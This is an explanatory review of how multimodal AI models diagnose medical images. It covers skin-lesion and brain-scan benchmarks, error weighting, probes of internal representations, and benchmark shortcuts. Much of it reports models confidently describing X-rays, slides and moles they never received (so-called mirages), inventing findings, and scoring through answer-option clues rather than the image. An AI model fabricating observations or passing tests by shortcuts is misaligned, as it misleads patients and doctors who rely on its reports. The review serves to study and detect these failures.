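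Listing the possible answers can hide a model's confusion between diseases, because the model only has to rule out the alternatives on the list. Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026), in *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy*, gave four models 208 image questions from a medical school's exams. They removed the clinical context and counted a question as correct only if a model got it right on all three attempts. ChatGPT-5.1 got 75.5%, Gemini 2.5 59.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 41.8% and Grok-4 34.6%. ChatGPT-5.1 got 67.8% of the questions that required a written answer, which implies about 85% of those with listed options. The two groups contained different questions, so some of that gap may come from difficulty. Still, a multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a model can distinguish lookalike diseases unless the lookalikes are among the options.

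### The confusion matrix and the cost of each error

A confusion matrix is a table counting how often each true condition received each possible diagnosis. In the invented example below, systems A and B each diagnose the same 100 skin lesions.

| True condition | A: melanoma | A: basal cell carcinoma | A: mole | B: melanoma | B: basal cell carcinoma | B: mole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (20) | 12 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
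| Basal cell carcinoma (20) | 2 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 6 |
| Mole (60) | 5 | 5 | 50 | 1 | 2 | 57 |

Both systems are right 80 times, but A classifies 2 cancers as harmless, while B does this with 14. A makes more of the other errors. It makes 10 needless referrals and confuses the two cancers with each other 8 times, while B makes each of these errors 3 times.

To compare the harm, a tester can weight each kind of error. Naming the wrong type of cancer matters because basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads, so a clinic may treat it less urgently than melanoma. Suppose a missed cancer counts as 10, the wrong type of cancer as 2 and a needless referral as 1. System A then scores 2 × 10 + 8 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 46, and System B scores 14 × 10 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 149. With these patients and the other two weights unchanged, A does less harm if a missed cancer counts for more than about 1.4 needless referrals.

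The ranking can reverse when cancer is rarer. If the same two systems, with the same error rates, assess 10,000 moles and 100 cancers, system A misses 5 cancers and makes about 1,670 needless referrals, while system B misses 35 cancers and makes 500 needless referrals. With the same weights, A's total harm is about 1,760 and B's is about 865. A is preferable only if a missed cancer counts as worse than about 40 needless referrals. Many people would count it that way, especially for melanoma, but a clinic with a long waiting list might find that the extra referrals delay treatment for patients who do have cancer. Testers therefore need to set the weights for a particular intended use before they see the results.

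Doctors already weight errors this way. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that dermatologists with more than ten years of experience named the exact diagnosis 74.2% of the time. PanDerm, a large model for skin images, did so 72.2% of the time from the image alone, and an older neural network 56.7%. The AI systems scored higher when the task was only to separate malignant from benign lesions, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. They correctly identified 94% to 97% of the benign lesions. Together, these figures imply a sensitivity of only 67% to 70%, so the software missed about three in ten cancers. The clinicians accepted more false alarms to avoid such misses. Balanced accuracy weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so the clinicians scored lower for a choice that most patients would probably want.

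### Two hundred biopsied skin lesions

In October 2026 the dermatologist Magnus Lynch published *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, which tested two leading general-purpose models on skin lesions (Lynch, 2026). Lynch drew 200 lesions at random from MILK10k, a public collection, with a fixed number for each of six diagnoses. Every lesion had a biopsy result. Half were melanomas, basal cell carcinomas, squamous cell carcinomas and actinic keratoses, which needed treatment or follow-up. The other half were harmless moles and seborrhoeic keratoses.

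GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 received a close-up photograph and a dermatoscope image of each lesion, with no patient history. Lynch asked the models for the most likely of the six diagnoses, a second choice, and whether the patient could safely go home without treatment, biopsy or follow-up. The models could also answer "unsure".

For comparison, Lynch used Inception v3, an image classifier that Google published in 2015. It is a convolutional neural network (CNN), an older design that returns a score for each diagnosis but no text. Lynch tuned it for about twenty minutes on 68,011 skin images from the ISIC Archive, a public collection.

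| Correct first choice | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Tuned CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (30) | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma (25) | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma (25) | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (20) | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole (50) | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (50) | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All (200) | 84 | 85 | 125 |

The CNN's overall lead is too large to be chance, but most of it came from harmless lesions. It correctly named 41 more lesions than GPT-6 Astra, and moles and seborrhoeic keratoses accounted for 34 of that difference. It correctly named only five more melanomas, and a difference that small among 30 could easily be chance. All three systems misnamed more than half of the melanomas.

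GPT-6 Astra identified all 25 basal cell carcinomas, but it also gave that diagnosis to 50 other lesions, 14 of which were melanomas. Claude Fable 5.1 diagnosed 53 lesions as actinic keratosis and was right about 12. Basal cell carcinoma is the most common skin cancer, so GPT-6 Astra's preference for it may partly reflect a bias towards common diseases. That bias can't fully explain the preference, because moles are far more common and the model recognised only 16 of 50.

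It is harder to tell from the diagnoses how many patients with cancer each system would have sent home. Both general-purpose models would have sent home at least one, because they mistook an invasive melanoma on the ear for a seborrhoeic keratosis, which is harmless. GPT-6 Astra named 8 of the 30 melanomas correctly and called 14 basal cell carcinoma, so it gave at most 8 a harmless label. For Claude Fable 5.1 the maximum is 19. The CNN had the highest accuracy, but it gave 14 melanomas a harmless label, more than GPT-6 Astra did, calling 8 of them moles and 6 seborrhoeic keratoses.

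By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra labelled at most 31 of the 100 lesions that needed care as harmless, Claude Fable 5.1 at most 54, and the CNN between 14 and 35. The ranges overlap, so the labels don't show which system was safest overall.

A clinic can also base discharge on the total chance of cancer rather than on the most likely diagnosis. Suppose the CNN gives a lesion a 45% chance of being a mole, 40% of being a melanoma, 10% of being a basal cell carcinoma and 5% of being a seborrhoeic keratosis. Its first choice is a mole, but the two cancers total 50%, and a clinic could keep every patient whose total exceeds a threshold such as 5%. The general-purpose models had to answer the discharge question in words, which gives a clinic less to adjust. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DERM, a narrow tool for skin lesions,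 now discharges patients without a dermatologist in 18 NHS trusts in south-east England.

Lynch's result comes from one author, one prompt and one collection of images. Every lesion had worried somebody enough to remove it, so the harmless ones were probably harder to diagnose than the moles people show a chatbot. The test did not compare the model with dermatologists reading the same images, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the images.

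The CNN also had an advantage. The same organisation, ISIC, released both MILK10k and the images that Lynch used for tuning, so the two collections may share cameras, clinics and labelling habits. Lynch removed all images of the test patients from the tuning data, so the CNN could not simply have memorised the test lesions, but it could still have benefited from these similarities. The general-purpose models received no examples. A fairer test would use lesions from hospitals that did not contribute to ISIC and give the general-purpose models some labelled examples. Until someone runs that test, the result is good evidence that a small tuned classifier can beat an untuned general-purpose model on images like those it was tuned on, but weaker evidence of how either would perform in a new clinic.

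### Brain scans and potential harm

Meddeb and colleagues measured accuracy and also had raters judge whether each diagnosis could harm the patient. Their 100 cases came from Radiopaedia, a public teaching collection. The models and the neuroradiologists received selected images, the patient's age and sex, and a clinical summary. The text averaged about nine words. The raters sorted harmful answers into treatment delay, misclassification as another disease, and overdiagnosis.

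| Percentage of cases | First diagnosis right | Harmful | Delay | Misclassification | Overdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologists (mean) | 86.2 | 15 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 35 | 28 | 16 | 11 | 1 |
| OpenAI o1 | 27 | 37 | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 90b | 24 | 30 | 14 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 23 | 32 | 17 | 14 | 1 |
| Grok-2-vision | 9 | 45 | 28 | 17 | 0 |

OpenAI's o1 had the second-best accuracy of the five models but the second-worst harm rate. Out of 100 cases, it was right in three more cases than Llama 3.2 and harmful in seven more. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they show that ranking models by accuracy can give a different order than ranking them by harm.

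The near absence of overdiagnosis is not reassuring, because all the cases showed disease. The models had no chance to diagnose an illness in a healthy person, which is where overdiagnosis would do the most damage. Neuroradiologists gave harmful answers in 15% of cases but wrong first diagnoses in only 13.8%, so the raters must have judged harm somewhat differently from accuracy. The raters also knew whether each answer came from a person or a model, though not which one. Their agreement was substantial but not perfect (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

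The five models are now old. *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 with their predecessors on 106 multiple-choice questions, also from Radiopaedia. The newer models did better than the older ones, and in some comparisons they matched or beat trainee radiologists. Experts answered 91.5% of the questions correctly, and the two newer models scored 24 and 22 percentage points lower. These scores are not comparable with the 35% above, because the models could choose from a list of answers. The study also didn't rate the harm of wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the remaining errors are less dangerous.

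### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

A model can confuse two diseases by misreading the image, or by reading it correctly and drawing the wrong conclusion. Jing, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification Accuracy*, tried to measure how often each happens. They built Neural-MedBench, a set of 200 tasks from 120 difficult neurology cases, with brain scans, patient records and clinical notes. Two neurologists read 100 randomly chosen wrong answers and assigned each a main cause.

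| Main cause | Share of wrong answers | What the neurologists saw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 51% | The model described the findings correctly but drew the wrong conclusion |
| Perception | 27% | The model missed or misread a visible feature |
| Invented finding | 13% | The model described something absent from the input |
| Missing knowledge | 9% | The model lacked a medical fact that the diagnosis required |

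Typical reasoning errors included confusing old damage with new and attributing several unrelated lesions to a single disease. Some models also gave too much weight to a bright area on one MRI sequence without checking it against another. A model might also report a ring-shaped lesion that wasn't there and base its diagnosis on it.

By contrast, Meddeb and colleagues found that the most common fault in all five of their models was an inaccurate description of the image, at rates from 35% for Gemini 2.0 to 72% for Grok-2-vision. Their scheme had no category for faulty reasoning and allowed several faults per answer, while Jing and colleagues assigned a single main cause, so the results suggest only tentatively that misreading is the bigger problem.

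The cases also differed. Neural-MedBench supplies long clinical notes, and a model can repeat a finding from the notes without detecting it in the image. Jing and colleagues chose the cases that demanded reasoning and used baseline models to filter out easy ones. A set of blurred phone photographs would probably produce far more perception errors. Meddeb and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which GPT-4 with vision reached 69% on brain MRI when given all the inputs, including a written description of the findings. That description helped the most, since it meant the model didn't have to interpret the image itself, and the image alone gave poor results.

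The 51% is also limited because the neurologists could judge only the reasoning that a model wrote down. The evidence on left and right showed that written reasoning can have a weak effect on the final answer, so a model might describe a finding correctly but choose its diagnosis on other grounds. The 51% therefore describes the answers on this benchmark better than it measures what went wrong inside the models.

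The medical school questions offer some evidence that reasoning is an additional difficulty. Lu and colleagues separated questions that asked only for recognition of a structure or feature from those that also required a diagnosis, and all four models did better on recognition alone. However, making a diagnosis may require seeing finer visual detail than naming an organ does, which could also explain part of the gap.

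Neural-MedBench is also hard for physicians. Senior physicians got 12 of the 30 direct diagnosis tasks right, and GPT-5 got 11. On the more complex cases, the physicians got 21 of 60 and GPT-5 got 17. Jing and colleagues describe a wide gap between physicians and models, but they treat MedGemma, which got 9 of 30, as the best model and overlook GPT-5's higher score in their own table. A benchmark that experts mostly fail is useful for finding weaknesses, but it cannot show how often a system would confuse diseases in ordinary patients.

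### Is the information missing or unused?

When a model confuses two diseases, the detail that separates them may be absent from its internal numbers or present without affecting the answer. Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) tested this in *MedProb* using open models, whose internal numbers anyone can read. They gave each model an image, a question and the possible answers, and recorded the numbers at every layer for the last token of the input. Without changing the model, they then used up to 1,000 questions with known answers to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from a weighted sum of those numbers.

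The probe was also trained with blank images in place of the real ones, to check that it used the image. The table gives the accuracy of two models on three public benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Model's own answers | Probe | Probe with blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | 76.6% | 84.1% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD | 69.6% | 75.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, PathVQA | 58.6% | 86.2% | – |
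| Llama 3.2 11B, SLAKE | 69.9% | 82.4% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, VQA-RAD | 68.1% | 76.0% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, PathVQA | 59.8% | 86.2% | – |

The probe, which read each model's internal numbers, beat that model's own answers every time, so the models held usable information that their answers did not reflect. In one pathology example, a model correctly described a lobed mass with a bluish, cartilage-like colour but wrongly concluded that it was a cartilage tumour, while the probe got the answer right.

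The blank-image results are a reason for caution about Nourbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion that the main bottleneck is often getting the information out of the model. On VQA-RAD, a probe that saw no image did about as well as the models did with the image. The probe had learned from up to 1,000 examples which answers tend to go with which questions, while the models had seen no examples. Seeing the image added only about 7 or 8 points to the probe's score on VQA-RAD and 15 or 16 on SLAKE. The largest gap was on PathVQA, which has no blank-image result.

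For a fairer comparison, they also trained two models on the benchmarks' own training questions. The gap between the models' answers and the probe disappeared on PathVQA, but the probe still led by 84.7% to 79.5% on SLAKE and by 70.3% to 59.5% on VQA-RAD. Even after training, the models therefore left some information unused on those two benchmarks.

Most of the questions also had only two possible answers, and many asked about something simpler than telling related diseases apart, such as whether an organ was present. A successful probe shows that information is recoverable, not that the model uses it. A probe can also fail when the information is present but in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out.

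Lynch's skin test gives some evidence on diseases that really do look alike. The CNN diagnosed more of the same pictures correctly. Unless its whole advantage came from familiarity with the collection, the pictures contained information that the general-purpose models did not use. When Lynch also counted second choices, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 84 to 134 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 85 to 138, so the second choice was right in 43% and 46% of their errors. Picking at random from the five remaining diagnoses would be right about 20% of the time, although a guesser who favoured the two harmless diagnoses, which made up half the lesions, could do better. The models had probably detected some of the difference between these diseases but ranked them badly.

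If the information is missing, better instructions won't help, and the developer has to supply it, for example with a dermatoscope image, an earlier scan, the patient's history or an encoder that preserves finer detail. General medical training is not a reliable substitute. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared 14 general-purpose models with their medical versions, and in 6 pairs the probe did better on the general-purpose model. MedGemma 4B scored 4.9 points below the model that Google built it from. The largest gain was 11.3 points, in a small model tuned with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

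If the model encodes the difference between two diseases but does not use it, simpler fixes may work. A developer could tune the model on pairs of lookalike diseases, or attach a small classifier to its internal activations and let a clinic set the classifier's threshold. Limiting the diagnoses the system is allowed to give could also reduce confusion, but it would force a wrong answer whenever the true disease is not on the list.

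Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of GPT-6 Astra or Claude, but they could show the model equal numbers of melanomas and seborrhoeic keratoses and ask it to choose only between those two. If its accuracy stays near 50%, the model probably either doesn't represent the distinction or can't use it. If it does well on the pair but poorly with six options, the problem is more in how it weighs the alternatives, and tuning has a better chance of fixing it.

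## Answering without using the image

A correct answer about a medical image does not prove that the model used the image. The blank-image probes suggested this, since they matched the models' accuracy on one radiology benchmark without any pictures. Such shortcuts may account for much of the published accuracy of medical models. Many of them do not work in a clinic, where nobody supplies a list of possible answers and the most common answer may be wrong for the patient.

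### Clues in the test itself

The text of a question may contain enough information to answer it. If it describes a tall, thin 20-year-old man with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, a collapsed lung is a good guess before anyone looks at the X-ray. Doctors use such facts, and a system that receives the patient's history should use them too. These facts are a problem only when the score is supposed to measure how well a model reads images.

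When the question says little, a model can still score well by giving the commonest answer, like the program described earlier that cleared everyone.

The wrong options can also reveal the right one. People who write exam questions tend to make the correct option longer and more specific than the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for such clues in 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical benchmarks. In 306 questions with a conspicuously long or specific correct option, they used GPT-5.4 to edit the options so that the correct one no longer stood out. Average accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often, so they probably favored length or detail. A more detailed wrong option may also be more believable, which would make the question harder for anyone.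 Removing absolute words such as "always" from wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points when the correct option was no longer the only one to include a location or direction.

Wang and colleagues also withheld parts of the input from 13 configurations of open models. The models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the full input and 54.0% without the image, a drop of 8.6 points. With only the answer options, they averaged 29.7%, compared with roughly 20% for random guessing.

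Some images contain clues that have nothing to do with the disease, such as an arrow pointing to the tumour, which a patient's own scan usually lacks. Wang and colleagues found arrows, circles or other added marks on thousands of the benchmark images, and 65 cases in which text on the image could reveal or nearly reveal the answer. After they edited such marks out of 200 images, three of the models lost 3 to 4 points, while some others lost little.

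Finally, a model may have memorised the test. Many medical benchmarks are public, and developers train models on text from the web, so the training data may include the questions and their answers. VQA-RAD, a widely used set of radiology questions, draws on a free online database. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, given no images, scored higher on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark. This could be because the model had learned either the test items or the habits of the people who wrote them. Private test sets prevent memorisation, but their wording can contain the same clues.

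### Invented images and invented findings

Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University use the word "mirage" for an answer that describes, without expressing doubt, an image the model never received. In an invented finding, the model receives an image but reports something the image does not show. Software can prevent most mirages by checking that an image arrived, but catching an invented finding requires someone who can read the image.

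Von der Stück and colleagues tested older models, and two radiologists found at least one invented finding in 74.4% of the 2,520 answers they checked. The rate ranged from 51.7% for Gemini 2.0 to 82.8% for Perplexity AI. The models named the wrong body region or type of scan in only 4.6% of answers. When the models also received clinical information about the patient, the share of answers with invented findings fell from 81.4% to 67.4%, but the models relied more on that information and less on the image.

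The invented details usually fit the diagnosis. The radiologists judged the findings Gemini 2.0 described to be plausible for its diagnosis in 95.6% of cases, but only 29.2% of its diagnoses were right. A doctor who checks only whether the explanation supports the diagnosis would therefore approve most of the wrong answers.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that an answer alone doesn't show whether a model used the image it received, so researchers compare its answers with and without the image. If the answers match, the model may have ignored the image, or it may have seen a fracture that it would have guessed anyway. Replacing the image is more informative. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), researchers swap an X-ray for one with the opposite label and count how often the answer changes. A model that never receives an image can't change its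 answer when the X-ray is swapped, yet one such model scored 55.3% on the study's full set of questions. Gemma-4-26B, which did receive the X-rays, scored 14.1 points more.

### How often models describe missing images

Asadi and colleagues measured mirages by writing 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sending them without any image to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". On average, the models answered as though they had the image more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also included an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, which testers often add to improve accuracy, most of the models did this 90% to 100% of the time.

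GPT-5 scored the answers and counted every one that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty, so the total could include some general answers that described nothing. In the published examples, though, the models clearly described images they didn't have. GPT-5 wrote a full report on a nonexistent chest X-ray and concluded that it was normal. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large fresh stroke in the left side of a brain. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and both gave textbook details. Asadi told Live Science, in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* (2026), that models "could make very rare, very specific things up."

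Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found similar rates in a larger test, reported in *Detect Before You Leap*. They tested 14 models on 19,004 samples, including some with unrelated or blank images, and measured mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%.

Gemini 3 Pro tended to diagnose serious disease when asked about medical images it had not been given. Asadi and colleagues asked it to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an ECG, a pathology slide and a mole, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" and refusals to diagnose were among the most frequent individual responses, but diagnoses of disease were more common overall. The most common diagnoses included heart attacks that need immediate treatment, melanomas and other cancers.

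This test covered only one model, and the prompt was leading. It stated that there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to name a disease. But a worried patient might write something similar, and some software adds an attachment count automatically.

### How much accuracy survives without images

Asadi and colleagues then asked how far models could get on ordinary benchmarks without the images. They defined a "mirage score" as

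accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images.

The mirage score is the share of a model's accuracy that remains when the images are removed. A model that gets 80% of questions right with the images and 60% without them has a mirage score of 75%. Four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images across six benchmarks, three of them medical. Scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

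These ratios include lucky guesses. The version of VQA-RAD used here had 430 yes-or-no questions. A model that answers 70% correctly with the images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of about 71%, even though it made no use of the text. The researchers also named the benchmark in their prompts, at least for the medical tests, and their own experiment suggests that this raises accuracy without images.

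Other figures in the same paper give lower ratios. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 correctly without images, or 32.1%, against 68.8% with them, a ratio of 0.47. The average ratio is about 0.63 across the nine combinations of model and benchmark for which the paper gives both numbers. Asadi and colleagues state that the accuracy without images always exceeded the accuracy that the images added, but this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on two of the three benchmarks. The counts may come from a separate run, but the headline figure of 70% to 80% is still probably too high for multiple-choice medical questions with five options.

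The next experiment by Asadi and colleagues gives stronger evidence that models can score well on a benchmark without using its images. ReXVQA contains about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers with the images removed. On a held-out test set, without seeing the X-rays, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average.

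Memorisation can't easily explain this result, because Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before the benchmark and the final test questions were not public. The model must have learned patterns from the training questions that also held in the test. The radiologists had no such training, so the comparison doesn't show who reads X-rays better. If a developer trains a vision-language model on ReXVQA and reports a higher score, the training may have taught the model the question writers' habits.

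Models also did worse when told that the image was missing. GPT-5.1 scored lower on most categories of question when the prompt said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, accuracy was higher in 23 of 30 subjects when the prompt did not mention the missing image. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model which behaves as if it has an image draws on hidden patterns that it does not use when openly guessing. But the instruction to guess also asked for written reasons, which may have contributed to the lower scores. Whatever the cause, benchmark developers who ask a model to guess in order to find questions answerable without the image will miss some of them.

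### The Microsoft stress tests

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested a wider range of disturbances on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. *Nature Medicine* published the work in June 2026.

The first test removed the images from two sets of journal quiz questions. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. GPT-4o lost almost 30 points on the NEJM questions and 1 point on the *JAMA* ones. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study judged that most *JAMA* questions could be answered from the text, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read images.

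The second test was limited to 175 NEJM questions that the clinicians judged to need the image. The researchers also excluded questions with clues in the text. Each question in the test had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. The last column of this table adjusts for guessing.

| Model | With image | Without image | Raw ratio | Ratio corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 0.57 | 0.38 |
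| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 0.07 | – |

The correction subtracts 20 points from both accuracies before dividing. For GPT-5, this gives (37.7 − 20) ÷ (66.3 − 20), or 17.7 ÷ 46.3, which is 0.38. Random guessing would get 35 questions right on average. GPT-5 got 116 right with the images, 81 more than chance, and 66 right without them, 31 more than chance.

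After the correction, most of GPT-5's success beyond guessing depends on the image, although the raw ratio of 0.57 suggests the opposite. But the researchers chose questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image, so the corrected ratio should be close to zero, and 66 correct answers are far too many to be luck. The correction also widens some gaps between models. On MicroVQA, it lowers GPT-5.1's ratio from 0.71 to 0.57 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.47 to 0.25.

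GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it frequently refused to answer. A doctor would want it to refuse when the image is missing, but a benchmark that counts only correct answers scores it below random guessing.

In the third test, Gu and colleagues shuffled the answer options. Without images, accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0% for GPT-5 and from 37.7% to 31.4% for o3, but didn't change for o4-mini. They take the drops as a sign that models had learned the positions of the answers. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. GPT-5 got 10 fewer questions right without images, but 8 more right with images after the same shuffle, and the researchers accept that the increase may be random.

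The fourth test replaced the wrong options with answers from other questions, one to four at a time. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily to 20.0% when all four were replaced. The original wrong options had therefore been helping it find the right one, either because the combination was familiar or because the set of diseases hinted at the answer. With images, the weaker options alone raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%.

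In one variation, the researchers replaced a single wrong option with "Unknown". Without the image, "Unknown" would have been the appropriate answer, but GPT-5's accuracy rose slightly, to 42.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini improved by more than 8 points, and o3 got slightly worse. Most of the models seem to have ruled out "Unknown" and chosen among the remaining diseases. Leading models also seldom chose "Unsure" in the tests on rare anatomy.

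In the fifth test, the researchers replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, which then became the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models depended on learned pairings of images and answers. But 51.7% is well above the 20% expected by chance, so GPT-5 must have used the new image in many cases. The replacement images may also have been harder to read, as the researchers acknowledge. Counting how often the models kept the old answer would distinguish a model that ignored the new image from one that misread it.

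In the sixth test, the researchers asked the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions. This lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. Some explanations supported correct answers with features that weren't in the image. In others, the model misread the image at the start and then built a longer argument on the mistake.

The published percentages shouldn't be used to describe current models. By June 2026, GPT-5 was ten months old and OpenAI had released several successors. In a rerun that month, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 79 out of 100, against 69 for earlier models. The total score doesn't show whether the newer model reads images better, declines more often when the image is missing, or has improved only on the easier tests. Newer releases also don't reliably refuse more often. GPT-4o was the oldest of the OpenAI models in the original study and the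 only one of them that often refused, and Asadi and colleagues saw higher mirage rates in some newer models than in their predecessors.

### Removing questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose a way to clean existing benchmarks, called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
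3. As an optional step, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, and remove whatever it answers correctly too.
4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, this time with images.

They applied it to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, leaving out the optional step. This removed about three quarters of the questions. MicroVQA shrank from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, shrank from 2,000 to 514, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 52.3%.

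B-Clean removes some questions only because a model guessed correctly. If a five-option benchmark had no clues and three models guessed independently, the chance that all three would get a given question wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so B-Clean would still remove 49% of the questions. It actually removed 74% to 77%, so real clues were common, but many of the removed questions were probably sound.

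B-Clean also lowers scores on the remaining questions. When a model can't interpret an image, it may give the answer it would have given without one. B-Clean has removed every question on which that answer was right, so it is now always wrong. This is a likely reason GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models not included in the cleaning.

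Cleaning made the comparison between the participating models fairer but changed its results little. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. The other two models swapped places on two of them, but on MedXpertQA-MM they were only 0.4 points apart before cleaning and 2 points apart afterwards.

Wang and colleagues instead repaired questions where they could. Their cleaned set, also called MedQA-MM, has 1,000 questions selected from 4,432. Given the image, question text and options, the models scored just 26.6%. Accuracy fell to 5.2% without the image and to 12.3% with only the options, but rose slightly, to 28.5%, when only the question text was removed.

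Such a low score could mean that models read medical images badly once the clues are gone, or that many of the remaining questions are flawed. When Wang and colleagues sorted 70 wrong answers by main cause, they attributed 36 to failures of perception or reasoning and 29 to problems with the question or its data. Doctors therefore need to check the questions in a cleaned benchmark before anyone takes a low score as evidence that models can't read the images.

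### When an upload fails

Missing images are also a hazard in ordinary use. A patient's photograph may fail to upload over a weak connection, or a hospital program may send the model the text of a request without the scan. Unless the model detects that the image is missing and asks for it, it may return a diagnosis that isn't based on any image, and the patient or doctor has no reason to suspect this.

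Suppose a hospital sends 100,000 images a year to a model and 1 in 1,000 gets lost. If the model describes the missing image 60% of the time, the hospital receives 60 invented reports a year. An invented melanoma could lead to a frightening and needless referral. An invented normal X-ray, like the one GPT-5 described, may be worse, because doctors are less likely to order further tests after a normal result. If another program summarises the report or uses it to set priorities, it becomes harder for anyone to notice that the scan was missing.

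Asadi and colleagues found that consumer chat products detected missing images more often than the programming interfaces developers use to build their own tools. Adding a line indicating that there was one attachment removed much of this protection. This is worrying because, when an upload fails, software could record an attachment without delivering it.

Developers can block an answer when no image arrives, and they can also train models to decline. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces the problem partly to training data in which every question comes with the right image, so a model never learns what to do without one. Across ten base models, its training method lowered the rate of mirage answers on missing or mismatched images from 45–88% to 3–18%. It eliminated mirages on blank images, but the models also declined some questions about valid images.

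Most of the remaining errors involved a real image of the right kind, but not the one the question was about. In a hospital, this could be another patient's chest X-ray. Software that checks only whether an image arrived would accept it, and the model might describe it correctly. To catch the mistake, the hospital has to check that the image belongs to the patient before the model receives it.

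## Inconsistent answers and misplaced confidence

Even when given the right patient's scan, a model can produce two different diagnoses if asked twice. A patient who asks only once can't tell whether the diagnosis would change, because the model can state it just as firmly either way.

### Why one case gets several answers

The simplest cause of inconsistent answers is random sampling. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 55% to "glioblastoma" and 45% to "metastasis" when it reaches the word that names a tumour. If the software samples from these probabilities, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 of the time, or just under half. At 95% and 5%, they will disagree about one time in ten. Repeated runs therefore disagree most when the probabilities are close, and a single answer doesn't show whether they are.

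Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Repeated runs then give much more similar answers, though not always identical ones, because tiny rounding differences on shared servers can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. Changing the wording or the order of the images still changes the probabilities themselves, and even a small change can reverse the answer when the probabilities are split 55 to 45.

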